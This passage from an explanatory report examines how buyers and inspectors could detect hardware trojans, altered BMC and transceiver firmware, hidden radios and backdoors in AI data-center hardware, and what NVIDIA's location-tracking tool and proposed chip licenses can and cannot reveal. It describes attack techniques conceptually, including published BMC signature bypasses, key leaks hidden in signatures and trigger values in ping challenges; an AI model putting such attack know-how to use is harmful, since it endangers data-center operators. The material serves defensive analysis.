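| Paul Scherrer Institute, 2017 | Circle about 10 micrometers wide | 14.6 nm | About a day | 28,000 years |
| Paul Scherrer Institute, 2024 | Circle up to 5 micrometers wide | 4 nm | 40 hours | 190,000 years |
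| NIST, 2026 | About 360 square micrometers | 75–80 nm | 10 hours | 2,600 years |

The area for NIST is estimated from the volume and the thickness of the circuit layers. All three totals are based on one machine running continuously.

Collecting less data or using faster equipment could reduce these times a great deal. Fonseca and colleagues found that less than two hours of data would have given a comparable image, which would cut their total to about 500 years. Physics Today reports that an upgrade to the Swiss synchrotron could in theory cut the 40 hours to one, which would bring the time for the die to about 4,700 years. In 2017, Holler thought that better synchrotrons, instruments and detectors could make his method 10,000 times faster. The die would then take just under three years, which is still much slower than with the electron microscope.

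RAVEN (Rapid Analysis of Various Emerging Nanoelectronics), a program of the US intelligence community's research agency, IARPA, aimed to develop tools that could quickly image all the layers of a modern chip. The results in the table fall far short of this for a die the size of a GPU. Aidukas, Phillips and colleagues (2025), in *High-resolution, Data-driven 3D X-ray Imaging of Microchips using Ptychography*, acknowledge that X-ray methods are too slow to inspect chips on a large scale. They plan to speed up scanning by using the fact that chips are made of flat layers. They also want to reduce the X-ray dose, which can damage the sample.

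For now, X-rays are better suited to a small area that an inspector already suspects. A square 100 micrometers wide would take about four months at the 2017 rate. If the upgraded synchrotron cuts 40 hours of imaging to one, the same square would take about three weeks at 4 nanometers. The images probably wouldn't show a dopant trojan, because they mainly show differences in density, and dopants barely change silicon's density.

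### How many chips to destroy

If an attacker altered the masks, the stencils a foundry uses to print chips, every chip made from them would contain the trojan. Stripping and photographing the layers of one chip would then be enough to find it, provided the pictures could show the change. The altered layouts in *Invisible Inversions* would produce a mask-level trojan like this.

The task is much harder if only some chips differ, perhaps because a foundry used a second set of masks for a few batches or someone swapped chips later. If 1% of a large shipment is altered, the chance that *n* randomly chosen chips are all clean is 0.99ⁿ, which falls below 5% when *n* reaches 299. An inspector who wants to be 95% sure of finding an altered chip therefore has to destroy 299 chips. If only 0.1% are altered, the number rises to 2,995.

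The 299 chips would cost about $9 million at an assumed $30,000 per GPU. Photographing them at 250 days each would take one microscope about 205 years, so finishing within a year would require about 205 microscopes. These figures also assume that the inspection never misses an altered chip. If it missed half, as the 2023 method did with logic swaps at 28 nanometers, the inspector would have to destroy 598 chips instead of 299.

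Random sampling is close to useless against an attack on a single customer. If one GPU in a shipment of 10,000 is altered, destroying 299 gives the inspector a 3% chance of finding it. For a 95% chance, the inspector would have to destroy 9,500. The sample also has to be random, because a supplier who chooses which chips to hand over can choose clean ones.

Agrawal and colleagues proposed a cheaper plan, in which the inspector strips only a few chips and measures the power fingerprints of the rest. But such measurements would probably miss a small trojan in a large GPU.

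### What the pictures can't be compared with

The first two chips the Swiss researchers imaged show why an image needs to be compared with the chip's layout. One was a detector chip that their own institute had designed, and its three-dimensional image matched the design perfectly. The other was an Intel processor. They got a detailed image of it too, but Robinson points out that they had no design to compare it with, so they could see how the transistors were connected but not whether Intel had intended those connections.

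An ordinary GPU buyer is in the same position. Without NVIDIA's layout, a laboratory could compare several chips with one another. If it could get chips from elsewhere, the comparison might expose a circuit present only in chips for one country, but not a circuit that every chip contains.

The laboratory could also try to reconstruct a netlist from the pictures and search it for suspicious logic. This search would have all the weaknesses of checking design files, and it would have to cover billions of gates without the names and comments that help engineers understand their own code. Mistakes in reading the pictures would add false connections. Sugawara and colleagues called netlist recovery an emerging research topic and left its cost out of their estimates.

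Even with the layout, the comparison can only show whether the foundry made what the designer sent, so it can't expose a backdoor that the designer put in. If NVIDIA gave a Chinese laboratory the layout of the H20 and every gate in the chip matched it, the laboratory would have good evidence that the foundry hadn't altered the design, but almost no evidence about whether NVIDIA had built in a backdoor.

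## How are altered firmware and added parts found in servers?

Inspectors looking for added parts or altered firmware in a server often have a reference to compare it with, which a GPU buyer checking a chip lacks. A server maker can share its board drawings, parts lists and approved firmware without revealing how the GPU works.

### Comparing a board with its drawings

Inspectors usually start by photographing both sides of the board. Software lines up the photos with the design files, which give the position and type of every part, and a person looks at anything extra, missing or different. Software can also read the markings on the parts and check them against the parts list. However, *Framework for Automatic PCB Marking Detection and Recognition for Hardware Assurance* (2023) warns that malicious parts may carry false markings, and suggests keeping a library of known tricks to check parts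 against.

X-rays show features a camera can't, such as buried copper layers and the solder under a chip. *A survey of Digital Manufacturing Hardware and Software Trojans* (2023) calls them a valuable tool for checking boards. But an ordinary X-ray flattens every layer into one picture, and silicon absorbs far less of the beam than copper or solder does. If an attacker hides a thin extra die inside a legitimate chip's package, it won't appear in a photograph and may barely show in an X-ray. To find it, a laboratory would have to open the package or compare a detailed scan with one of a clean part.

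Weighing a board is quick but can miss small added parts. A part the size of a grain of rice weighs about 30 milligrams, or 0.003% of a one-kilogram board, and the weight of solder probably varies by more than that between normal boards. A battery-powered tracker, like those US authorities reportedly hid in some shipments, would be much easier to notice.

Inspectors can also measure the board's power draw and compare it with a clean board's. This works best when the server is plugged in but switched off, because only the BMC and a few other parts are running. Even so, an implant that used 10 milliwatts would add only 0.1% to a standby load of 10 watts.

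A more sensitive electrical test doesn't depend on the added part doing anything. Safa, Schaumont and Tajik (2024), in *Parasitic Circus*, sent weak signals of many frequencies into a board's power wiring and recorded how much came back. Every part connected to the wiring changes this reflection. They calculated the expected reflection from the design files, so they didn't need a golden board, which only a trustworthy factory could supply. To imitate tampering, they added capacitors to a board of their own design and scored how far each version was from each simulated one. A lower score means a closer match:

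| Simulated design | Score of the matching board | Score of the closest altered board |
|---|---|---|
| 2 capacitors | 23.8 | 41.8 (one extra) |
| 3 capacitors | 30 | 33 (one missing) |
| 5 capacitors | 21.3 | 60.2 (two extra) |
| 7 capacitors | 170 | 715 (two missing) |
| 9 capacitors | 212 | 1,210 (two missing) |

The matching board always had the lowest score, but sometimes by a small margin. The scores of 30 and 33 were close because the capacitor in question was on a separate power supply, which the probe wasn't connected to. An inspector also has to choose a pass mark in advance. A mark of 50 would work for the five-capacitor design but would reject a good board with seven.

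Safa and colleagues note that a mismatch doesn't prove tampering and needs further investigation. Server makers often approve several suppliers for the same part, so a legitimate substitute could also cause a mismatch. A server board also has far more parts than the 242 on the study's test board, so it would be harder to simulate accurately.

### Listening for radios

A hidden radio, like those reportedly found in some Chinese inverters, would bypass the data center's network. To look for one, inspectors put the server in a shielded room, which keeps out broadcasts and phone signals, and scan the radio spectrum with an antenna. Computers emit radio noise by accident, so inspectors compare the scan with one from a clean server or look for signals that match a known radio standard.

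A shielded room can itself keep a hidden radio from transmitting. A cellular modem normally listens for a base station before it transmits, and the shielding blocks that signal. Inspectors can get around this by bringing in a small test base station, but they can't prompt a radio that waits for a secret command or a certain date. If a radio transmits for one second a day at a random time, an hour of listening has about a 4% chance of detecting it. A satellite-positioning receiver doesn't transmit at all.

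A radio test that finds no signal has to be combined with a physical search. A radio needs an antenna, and many antennas are big enough to see in a photograph, although an attacker could use a copper track that looks like ordinary wiring. Handheld detectors that find hidden electronics by their response to a radio beam don't help, because the server's own electronics respond too.

### Reading out the stored code

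The BMC, the server's remote-management computer, shows why firmware checks matter. An operator can use it to switch the server on and off, see the screen and type from another city, start the server from a virtual disk, and update other firmware. *PMFault* (2023) describes how researchers used the BMC of a Supermicro X11SSL-CF board to reach the chip that regulates the processor's voltage. An attacker could raise the voltage far enough to destroy the processor permanently.

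The researchers attached a cheap programming device to the board's flash memory and copied the BMC's firmware. They found a complete Linux operating system that was neither encrypted nor signed. Without a signature, a BMC cannot verify that firmware came from its maker.

An inspector can make the same kind of copy and compare it with the maker's official file. The copy will contain settings, logs and serial numbers that differ between servers, so the inspector has to separate these from the code. The inspector also needs to read the memory from outside, because any firmware version the BMC reports comes from the code under suspicion.

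Even a firmware copy read directly from the flash memory can look clean when the baseboard management controller (BMC) is running altered code. The implant that Trammell Hudson demonstrated in 2018 sat on the connection between the flash memory and the BMC and changed the code on its way through. The code stored in the memory stayed clean, so an inspector would need to find the implant or check what the BMC had loaded.

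The BMC is also one of many parts with firmware to check. MITRE ATT&CK's *Module Firmware*, an entry in a public catalog of attack techniques for industrial systems, warns that plug-in modules may check their firmware less strictly than the main device does. Many chips keep firmware in internal memory that an inspector can't read.

### When the signature check fails

Secure boot is meant to stop altered firmware from running. Each piece of startup code verifies the maker's signature on the next. The first piece is in read-only memory, so an attacker can't replace it with an update.

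Supermicro's newer BMCs check signatures, but researchers have found ways around the check. NVIDIA's security team reported the first, which Supermicro disclosed in January 2025. The update file listed the regions that the check should cover, so an attacker could keep the original code in a region that the check covered and put altered code where the BMC would run it. The security company Binarly studied Supermicro's fix and reported in September 2025 that a modified version of the attack still worked. It also reported a second flaw of the same type, which bypassed the board's hardware root of trust as well as the signature check.

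These flaws would have let an attacker with administrator access to the BMC plant firmware that survived reinstalling the operating system and still appeared to be officially signed. Supermicro said it knew of no attacks. An inspector could have found the altered firmware by comparing the whole flash memory with the official file.

A flaw in MegaRAC, the BMC software that the US company AMI supplies to many server makers, was easier to exploit. The BMC accepted some requests without a password if they seemed to come from inside its own server, and an outsider could fake this to take full control of the BMC. Eclypsium, a security company that sells firmware checks, found the flaw while studying AMI's patch for a similar one that Eclypsium had reported in 2023, and published it in March 2025 as CVE-2024-54085. The flaw affected HPE's Cray XD670, which holds eight NVIDIA GPUs, among others.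 In June 2025, CISA added it to its list of flaws that attackers are known to have exploited. It was the first BMC flaw on the list, though CISA didn't say who had used it or against whom.

Researchers found all of these flaws by studying the software and its patches, not through a routine inspection of a customer's server. Nothing suggests that AMI or Supermicro put them there on purpose. Installing the patch fixes the flaw but doesn't remove anything an attacker has already planted. Eclypsium's *AI is Critical Infrastructure* points out that an operator has to check separately that the machine is clean.

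### One attestation exchange

While secure boot accepts or rejects code inside the device, where the operator can't see the decision, measured boot produces a record that the operator can check. Before each piece of code runs, the device calculates its hash, a short fingerprint that changes if even one bit of the code does, and stores the hash where later code can't erase it. In attestation, the device signs the stored hashes and sends them to a verifier, a program that the operator trusts.

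Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2025), in *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, followed this process on an NVIDIA H100. The verifier ran in a confidential virtual machine, a protected area of the server whose memory the rest of the server can't read. The exchange went like this:

1. The verifier collects a chain of five certificates. Two come from the GPU, including one for an identity key that is unique to the chip and fixed in it during manufacture. The other three come from NVIDIA's driver. The verifier replaces the last of these, NVIDIA's root certificate, with its own copy in case someone has tampered with the driver.
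2. It checks the signatures along the chain and asks an NVIDIA server whether the company has revoked any of the certificates.
3. It requests a report from the GPU. The report has 64 records, each with the hash of a component such as a piece of firmware or a group of settings. The GPU signs it with a key derived from a secret in the chip and from the firmware it has loaded.
4. The verifier reads the driver and firmware versions from the report, downloads NVIDIA's reference files for them and checks the signatures on those files.
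5. It compares the records with the values that the reference files allow. If one doesn't match, the GPU fails. If they all match, the operator can let the GPU start work.

This is a strong check on an assembler, a shipper or a dishonest cloud employee, because anyone who loaded altered firmware would have to produce the right hashes without the chip's secret key. Operators can run similar checks on several of NVIDIA's network cards, data processing units and switches, according to NVIDIA's *Device Attestation and CoRIM-based Reference Measurement Sharing*.

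A device can pass attestation even if some of its records weren't checked. The verification tool used for *EnclaveX* (2026), a system for running AI on protected processors, didn't recognize all of the H200's records, so the researchers skipped the unknown ones and checked the rest. Attestation also describes the device at only one moment. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) defines it as a signed measurement of the software loaded at launch, so an attacker who later exploits a flaw in approved firmware may not change any hash.

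The most important limit of attestation is that the chip's maker supplies the references. NVIDIA provides the chip's identity, the root certificate, the revocation service, the firmware and the list of correct hashes. If NVIDIA put a hidden command in its firmware and signed it, the hash would match the reference file and the GPU would pass. Attestation proves only that the GPU is running code NVIDIA approved. It doesn't measure the chip's circuits, so it can't detect a hardware trojan either.

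Buyers could compare their reference files with one another. This would make it riskier for NVIDIA to approve a special firmware version for a single country, because that country's files would contain hashes that nobody else had. A backdoor in the version that everyone gets would still pass the comparison.

Outsiders can't easily examine the code behind the signature, because most of the firmware is closed. Gu and colleagues tested how much of the H100 remained visible to the rest of the server when the chip was in protected mode. They read about 4.2 million register positions, and 1,042 of them still returned a value other than zero or an error. NVIDIA hasn't published what most of its registers do, so the researchers couldn't explain these and asked the company to. The registers probably have ordinary management functions, but the ones that attackers used in the iPhone case had no public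 description either.

Protected mode also does not guarantee that the server will stay available, so it does not protect against a kill switch. Nor is it designed to stop sophisticated physical attacks, such as opening the chip's package. In TEE.fail, a 2025 physical attack, researchers extracted signing keys from protected processors. This and other physical attacks that year showed that someone with physical access to a server may be able to forge the evidence that attestation relies on.

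### Watching the network

A hidden function in a server usually has to use the network to send data out or receive a command. An operator can record this traffic at a switch or a tap in the cable. The recording equipment has to be outside the server so that none of the server's own computers can hide traffic from it.

Checking network traffic is easiest on an isolated server, since it should send very little. The baseboard management controller (BMC) responds to the operator's management system, and the server may set its clock, look up internal addresses and send logs to a known machine. The operator lists these connections and treats everything else as suspicious. A lookup of an unfamiliar domain name or a hardware address that doesn't belong to any listed part would stand out. Kaspersky discovered an attack on its employees' iPhones by noticing this kind of odd traffic.

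Legitimate functions complicate the list. In the exchange above, the verifier contacted NVIDIA's servers twice, to check for revoked certificates and to get the reference files. An operator who suspects NVIDIA may not want its GPU servers to contact the company. The operator could keep copies of the reference files inside the data center, but then wouldn't learn when NVIDIA revoked a certificate.

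If a server is allowed to send encrypted telemetry to its maker, the operator can see the destination, the time and the amount of data, but not whether a message contains a temperature or a stolen key. IAPS's *Accelerating AI Data Center Security*, a think tank report, points out that the weights of a leading AI model, the numbers that store what it has learned, take up terabytes and are therefore hard to smuggle out. At one extra megabyte a day, sending a terabyte would take about 2,700 years. Operators can therefore limit the theft of models by capping outgoing traffic, including on the management network, which the report identifies as another way out. A cap does almost nothing to stop the theft of a 256-bit encryption key, which is 32 bytes long and would fit in a single message.

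A dormant function produces no traffic to record. An attacker could trigger a kill switch with one incoming message, perhaps hidden in an ordinary request to an AI model, and the switch would not need to reply. On a fully isolated server, the attacker would need another way to deliver the message, such as a radio, an insider or an update.

### What an optical transceiver could do

Optical transceivers are a harder case because all traffic on a link passes through them. US officials reportedly worry that Chinese suppliers could use them to steal data, install malware or disrupt data centers. In *With FCC ban on new Chinese-made optical transceivers for DCs likely* (Schuman, 2026), analysts called the concern valid but so far hypothetical.

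A module's management connection gives its firmware little access to the host, which is usually a switch or network card. OIF's *CMIS* (2025), a guide to the industry's standard for managing these modules, describes a two-wire connection controlled by the host. The host reads and writes the module's registers. The module can respond and raise an alert, but it can't access the host's memory directly. To install malware on the host this way, the module would have to send responses that exploited a bug in the host's software.

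Cignal AI, an optical market analysis firm, concludes in *FCC Ban on New Chinese Optical Modules* (2026) that there is no real security risk. It gives largely the same reasons as Quinn, and adds that transceivers can't store or analyze data. That is probably true of ordinary modules, but not of every module that fits the socket. The blogger benjojo examined one that contained a small Linux computer with 512 megabytes of memory and 3.6 gigabytes of storage. In *FlexSFP* (2025), Tulumello, Rivitti and colleagues put a programmable chip in a standard-size module. Their design can filter and change traffic while using the usual 1 to 3 watts, and they plan to let operators reprogram it over the network. They also outline a version that could generate its own traffic.

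Both examples are much slower than the modules in AI data centers. The FlexSFP prototype uses a 10-gigabit format, while current AI links run at 800 gigabits a second or more. Analyzing all the data at that speed would take far more power, but a malicious module could instead watch for one short pattern and then shut down the link or corrupt some of the data.

Encryption protects against spying through a pluggable module only if the data is encrypted before it reaches the module. An OIF project on 1.6-terabit-per-second links covers encryption for pluggable modules, including encryption by a module's own signal processor. A module that does its own encryption receives the unencrypted data and handles the keys, so a buyer who distrusts the module's maker should have the switch or server encrypt the data instead.

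Checking a module's firmware is harder than checking a BMC's. *CMIS Command Data Block (CDB)*, a seminar for OIF (Lim and Forsythe, 2024), explains that the CMIS standard specifies how a host sends an update but leaves file signatures and encryption to each vendor. A module may block the host from reading its firmware back, for security reasons. It also stores at least two versions, and the host can load a new one in the background and switch to it later, so an inspector has to check all of them. Version 5.3 of the standard adds commands for requesting a device certificate and a signature. These can help expose a counterfeit, but they have the same weakness as GPU attestation if the maker is the suspect.

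An inspector can learn more by placing the module between two traffic testers. An unaltered module should deliver every bit it receives and add none. Unexplained delay could mean that something is processing the data. The inspector can also record traffic on the two-wire connection to check for malformed responses, and open a few modules to look for extra processors or memory.

The traffic test doesn't damage modules, so a buyer could test every one. A single cluster built on NVIDIA's GB200 needs nearly 18,500 modules, according to the Foundation for American Innovation's *China's Hidden Point of Leverage* (2026). If each test took ten minutes, one test station would need about 18 weeks to check them all, and ten stations would need less than two weeks.

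A module that stayed dormant until it received a particular 64-bit pattern would almost certainly pass. Encryption in the switch would make that trigger harder to use, because an outsider can't choose what the encrypted data looks like. The attacker would have to signal the module another way, perhaps through the timing or size of messages.

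## Can a buyer confirm what a built-in location tracker does?

A hidden function is hard to find because inspectors don't know what to look for. When a chipmaker announces a location tracker, the buyer knows it exists but still has to find out whether it does only what the maker says. On 30 November 2026, NVIDIA said it would require some foreign cloud companies to use its tracking software. Congress is also considering the Chip Security Act, which would make exporters verify where their advanced AI chips are. A buyer can check a good deal about the messages such a tracker sends, but checking the firmware that produces them is much harder, and NVIDIA can change that firmware with an update.

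### Timing a signed reply

In ping-based location verification, servers at known places measure how quickly a chip answers a signed message. The method relies on the kind of secret key that GPUs already use for attestation. For a GPU that should be in Malaysia, one check would go like this:

1. A trusted server in Singapore, called a landmark, sends the GPU a random number and starts a clock.
2. The GPU signs the number with a key in the chip and sends back the signature.
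3. The landmark stops the clock when the reply arrives and checks the signature, which shows which chip answered. Because the number is new each time, a smuggler can't record replies in advance.
4. Software converts the delay into the greatest distance the chip could be from the landmark.

Signals in optical fiber travel about 200 kilometers per millisecond. If a landmark gets a reply in 10 milliseconds, the signal traveled at most 2,000 kilometers there and back, so the chip is within 1,000 kilometers of the landmark. Shenzhen, in southern China, is about 2,600 kilometers from Singapore, and a reply from there would take at least 26 milliseconds, so a 10-millisecond reply to a landmark in Singapore rules out Shenzhen. Each landmark's reply time sets the radius of a circle around it, and the chip must be in the area where all the circles overlap.

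An attacker can add delay but can't remove it, as Dorsey (2026) explains in *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem*, written for the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank. Extra delay makes the circle bigger, which looks suspicious, but never makes a distant chip seem close. A relay in Malaysia that forwarded the challenge to a GPU in China would still have to wait for the answer. However, the 1,000-kilometer limit assumes that the signal travels through fiber. Radio signals travel through air at about 300 kilometers per millisecond, so a smuggled chip with a radio link along the whole route could in theory be 1,500 kilometers away.

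The chip also needs time to sign. If signing takes 5 milliseconds and the landmark is 30 kilometers away, the total delay is 5.3 milliseconds, which shows only that the chip is within 530 kilometers of the landmark. Subtracting the 5 milliseconds would narrow the estimate, but a smuggler who found a way to sign almost instantly could then be nearly 500 kilometers farther away than the result suggested.

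Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) says location verification is accurate to about 20 miles (32 kilometers) at best, according to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026). That distance corresponds to a round trip of about a third of a millisecond, so such accuracy requires a landmark very close to the chip and a precise allowance for the time the chip takes to sign its reply. Telling Malaysia from China requires much less accuracy. Hanoi is harder because it is only about 140 kilometers from the Chinese border, so a landmark there would need a reply within about 1.4 milliseconds to rule out China.

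### What the landmark doesn't learn

A location check shows the landmark which chip replied, when it replied and how far away it could be, and usually a network address. It doesn't require information about what the chip is computing, and it doesn't reveal who is using it. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law, a US policy group that opposes the bill, points out that a GPU in Singapore could belong to Google's or Microsoft's regional cloud or to a Chinese shell company. The Standard reports that some Chinese companies also rent NVIDIA chips in foreign data centers. A location check wouldn't flag those chips, because they are where they should be.

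A chip that is switched off can't sign anything. IAPS's *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* notes that the method therefore offers little visibility during shipping and storage, before installation. This gap is serious because investigators have found that smugglers usually divert chips in transit. A chip's silence is also ambiguous, since the chip may just be off for repairs. If 1% of 100,000 GPUs were off for repairs at any time, someone would have to account for 1,000 silent chips, and a smuggler could claim that a missing chip was one of them.

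Tee and Happel warn in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification* that a smuggler with physical access to a chip may also be able to extract its key. The TEE.fail attack on protected processors makes this a realistic concern. With the key, a small computer in Malaysia could answer for a GPU in China. Tee and Happel propose identifying each GPU by physical differences in its hardware instead of by a key. Their method recognized up to 100% of GPUs in small tests, but in practice it would have to distinguish far more GPUs.

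### From demonstration to requirement

IAPS's *Location Verification for AI Chips* concluded that verifying location with software alone was feasible and relatively cheap. Developers have since demonstrated the method on NVIDIA's H100, using Google Cloud Run servers as landmarks, according to Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*. James Petrie of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with AI risk, told Transformer that NVIDIA's documentation shows the processors already contain the necessary key. IAPS estimates that a full system would need 100 to 500 new landmark servers at about $25,000 a year each, or $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year in total.

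In September 2026, CSET compared pings with GPS, estimates based on network connections, inventory software, and inspections in person, by mail or by video. Jacob Feldgoise, a co-author of the study, explained the results to Tavenner (2026) in *Should We Track AI Chips?* Only pings and physical inspections met the study's requirements that a method be verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable. The researchers then simulated more than 10 million scenarios with different assumptions, and physical inspections never found more diverted chips per dollar than pings. Feldgoise still said that pings have serious limitations and recommended physical inspections as a supplement. The study assessed these methods as tools for enforcing export rules, not whether a chip's owner can check what the tracker does.

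NVIDIA introduced its own tool, Fleet Intelligence, in December 2025. TRT World's *Nvidia developing chip location tech to curb AI processor smuggling* described it before its release as optional software that customers install on their servers. It monitors the condition and inventory of a company's GPUs and estimates their location from delays in communication with servers run by NVIDIA. NVIDIA planned to offer it first for its Blackwell chips. According to the news site Infobae, the company confirmed to Reuters that the tool could show which country a chip was in, but did not say whether it would work against smuggling.

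In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which NVIDIA belongs, told Congress that the bill's requirements were untested and potentially infeasible. But in November Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat and cosponsor of the bill, told MIT Technology Review that NVIDIA's representatives had privately reacted to the idea of chip tracking with "yeah, of course we can do this", as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Rep. Foster Says Nvidia Privately Told Him It Could Implement Chip Tracking* (2026). Foster said that they never put this in writing, and NVIDIA did not respond to the magazine's request for comment.

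Foster's recollection matters less now that NVIDIA has a working product, Fleet Intelligence. On 30 November, NVIDIA said that the tool covered more than 100,000 data center GPUs and that the company would require it for "non-US Neocloud providers". Neoclouds are newer cloud companies that mostly rent out AI chips. NVIDIA says the purpose is to let these customers verify the identity and location of their chips for audits by the Bureau of Industry and Security, which enforces US export controls. NVIDIA will also continue to inspect customers' sites.

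NVIDIA gave no start date, and TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* reports that the company disclosed no penalties or enforcement procedure. Tavenner cites an estimate that smugglers took more than 450,000 advanced AI chips into China in 2024 and 2025, over four times the number of GPUs that Fleet Intelligence covers. NVIDIA has dismissed smuggling as "a drop in the bucket" and says that recent court cases involved less than 0.5% of its products. But those cases include only smuggling that investigators caught, while the larger estimate tries to include undetected smuggling as well.

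### Is a required tracker a backdoor?

A tracker that the maker announces and documents is not a backdoor, because a backdoor is hidden. But the tracker's software could contain a flaw or an undisclosed function, and critics worry about both.

The Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law argues that sensitive American systems would use the same chips, and that a hacker who found a flaw in the tracker might locate the chips or even disable them. It also says trackers would need extra components and power. That objection doesn't apply to the H100 demonstrations, which used hardware already in the chip.

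The concern about new flaws is more convincing. In October 2026 the security firm Lava reported that operators had left another NVIDIA monitoring tool, DCGM Exporter, open to the internet. Anyone could read the models and unique identifiers of more than 12,000 GPUs without a password. The Vanguard USA's *Exposed GPU monitors reveal Nvidia B300s on China IPs* adds that Lava had found a flaw that let outsiders crash the monitoring, and that NVIDIA then fixed the flaw. Neither problem gave anyone control of a GPU, but they show that software for monitoring chips can leak information about them and become a target itself.

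NVIDIA and the Center cite the Clipper chip as a warning. The US National Security Agency developed the chip to encrypt phone calls and data, and the government announced it in 1993. Each conversation carried an extra block of data called the Law Enforcement Access Field. Officials who held the right keys could use it to recover the conversation's encryption key and listen in. In 1994 Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T, found that only a 16-bit checksum protected the field from forgery. A user could try random fields until one passed, which took about 65,000 attempts on average, and then hold an encrypted conversation that officials couldn't read. According to the Center, only one commercial phone ever used the chip.

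This flaw let users shut the government out, although the Center describes it as allowing unauthorized access through the backdoor. Blaze's discovery is therefore a better precedent for a smuggler forging a tracker's replies than for a hacker taking over a GPU. It also supports the broader point that government engineers can make basic mistakes in a system they consider secure.

The Center for AI Safety Action Fund rejects the comparison with Clipper in *The Chip Security Act*, its defense of the bill. It argues that Clipper was special hardware built to expose private conversations, whereas ping-based verification needs only a software update and doesn't read the chip's data. It also says the software could not slow a chip down or switch it off, even if someone moved the chip to another country. On privacy, Dorsey similarly argues that a chip can confirm its location without sending any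 additional data.

These answers are right about a simple ping, but less convincing about what else a tracking requirement might lead to. The Action Fund says that the bill forbids kill switches, but the passage it quotes says only that the bill doesn't require them. Fleet Intelligence also collects more than a ping would, because it monitors GPUs as well as locating them. The Action Fund acknowledges that power measurements, a common kind of telemetry, could reveal when a company is training a model.

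Beijing alleged that the H20 allowed both tracking and remote shutdown, which Chinese state media also alleged. Evidence that a chip can be tracked does not show that it can be shut down remotely, because shutdown needs firmware or a management computer that will act on a command. Sharma makes the same distinction in *'Kill switch'*, a newspaper column about the danger to national sovereignty, and concedes that there is no widely documented case of a major chipmaker admitting that it had remotely disabled customers' chips over an export violation.

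NVIDIA's new requirement weakens the distinction the company drew in 2025 between hardwired controls and optional software that the user controls. A neocloud required to run Fleet Intelligence may still be able to uninstall it, but doing so would break NVIDIA's rules.

In 2027, Foster plans to introduce another proposal, which would require a license to operate an advanced processor. Each chip would have to verify its license before it connected, so whoever issued the licenses could stop a chip from working by refusing to issue or renew one. That would be a kill switch, even if the law described it openly and officials used it only against smugglers. Supporters could no longer answer critics by saying that the system can't disable anything.

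Such a license might not need an internet connection. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law describes a 2024 proposal from the research organization RAND in which each license would cover a limited amount of processing and the owner would have to renew it periodically. Disconnecting the chip would block a remote shutdown command, but the license would still expire.

### What a foreign buyer could test

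A cloud company in Malaysia or the Gulf can check some of these claims itself. For the rest, it has to rely on NVIDIA or on an auditor it trusts more.

| Claim | What the buyer can check | What the buyer has to trust |
|---|---|---|
| The tracker reveals only a rough location | Timing, using the buyer's own landmarks | How NVIDIA combines the result with other data |
| It doesn't send models or other private data | The amount and destination of traffic; the contents, with the right source code | That signatures contain no hidden message |
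| It can't disable a chip | Whether the chip works with the tracker blocked | That the firmware contains no dormant command |
| It will stay this way | Which firmware version is running | What future updates will do |

**Traffic capture** is the easiest test, because the buyer can do it without NVIDIA's help. For a simple ping, the recorded messages should be small and regular. If 10,000 GPUs each answered once an hour with a 100-byte signature, they would send a total of 24 megabytes a day. Even if every byte secretly carried part of a model, sending a terabyte would take about 114 years. The buyer could therefore be confident that nobody was stealing a large model through the pings.

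An encryption key is small enough to hide in a single reply. Many signature methods use a random number that the signing device chooses. Malicious firmware could choose that number so that an accomplice could recover a secret from the signature, which would look normal to anyone else. The signature would still be valid, so the buyer couldn't detect the leak by verifying it.

If Fleet Intelligence encrypts its telemetry, the buyer also can't read the contents from a recording. Source code for the agent, the part that runs on the customer's server, would solve much of this problem. Engineers could see which measurements the agent collects, compile the program themselves, and check that it matches the version NVIDIA supplies. But the agent requests a signature from the GPU, which produces it using closed firmware in its security processor. The agent's source code wouldn't show what that firmware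 does. For that, NVIDIA would have to publish the firmware too, in a form that lets outsiders confirm that the chip runs the published code.

The buyer can partly test the claim that the tracker can't disable anything. If GPUs keep working for 90 days with the tracker blocked, their current firmware probably doesn't need a license that expires sooner. The test can't rule out a longer license or a shutdown command that nobody has sent.

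The ping could deliver such a command. The landmark generates the random number it sends, so someone who controlled the landmark could instead send a particular number that triggered a hidden function. In a recording, this number would look like any other challenge. A safer design would let the buyer's server combine the landmark's number with its own random number before passing the result to the GPU. The landmark could still check the signature if it received both numbers, but whoever controlled it could no longer choose exactly what reached the GPU. The buyer can't make this change alone, because the landmark's software would have to support it.

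An **outside audit** could cover more if NVIDIA let an independent laboratory examine the source code in confidence and publish the hash of the version it approved. The buyer could then use attestation to confirm that each GPU was reporting that version. This would replace some of the buyer's trust in NVIDIA with trust in the laboratory, so it matters who chooses the laboratory. A Chinese buyer would have little reason to accept one answerable to the US government, and NVIDIA might not want to show its code to one answerable to the Chinese government. The audit wouldn't cover the chip's circuits, and the buyer would still rely on NVIDIA's hardware to report the hash accurately.

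Each audit would apply to only one version, so the laboratory would have to examine the firmware again whenever an update changed it. A buyer could delay updates until then, but would go without security fixes like the one for DCGM Exporter. The buyer might also break NVIDIA's conditions if the company required the latest version.

Some buyers could avoid the tracker. The Action Fund says the bill would accept on-site audits for data centers with no outside connection, and physical inspections also met CSET's criteria. An inspector can check serial numbers without a network connection to the GPUs. But NVIDIA's new requirement names Fleet Intelligence, so a neocloud would need NVIDIA's agreement to use inspections instead.

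No technical test can show what NVIDIA will put in a future update. Even if the company sincerely promised never to add a remote shutdown, Congress could later pass a law like Foster's that required something close to one. To protect itself, a foreign buyer needs to control when updates are installed and have enough computing capacity from other suppliers to keep working if NVIDIA's chips stop.

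## How does the US government check chips, and why is this called inadequate?

Unlike a foreign cloud company, the US government runs its own chip laboratories, decides which factories may make classified chips, and can keep equipment off the market. But it designed most of its checks for other kinds of hardware, and no agency appears to routinely inspect the GPUs in private data centers.

| Body | What it does | Hardware it reaches |
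|---|---|---|
| Defense Microelectronics Activity (DMEA) | Accredits chip suppliers | Mainly custom military chips |
| Joint Federated Assurance Center (JFAC) | Helps weapons programs assess chips and software | Pentagon systems, on request |
| DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency | Pays for new detection and protection methods | Research prototypes |
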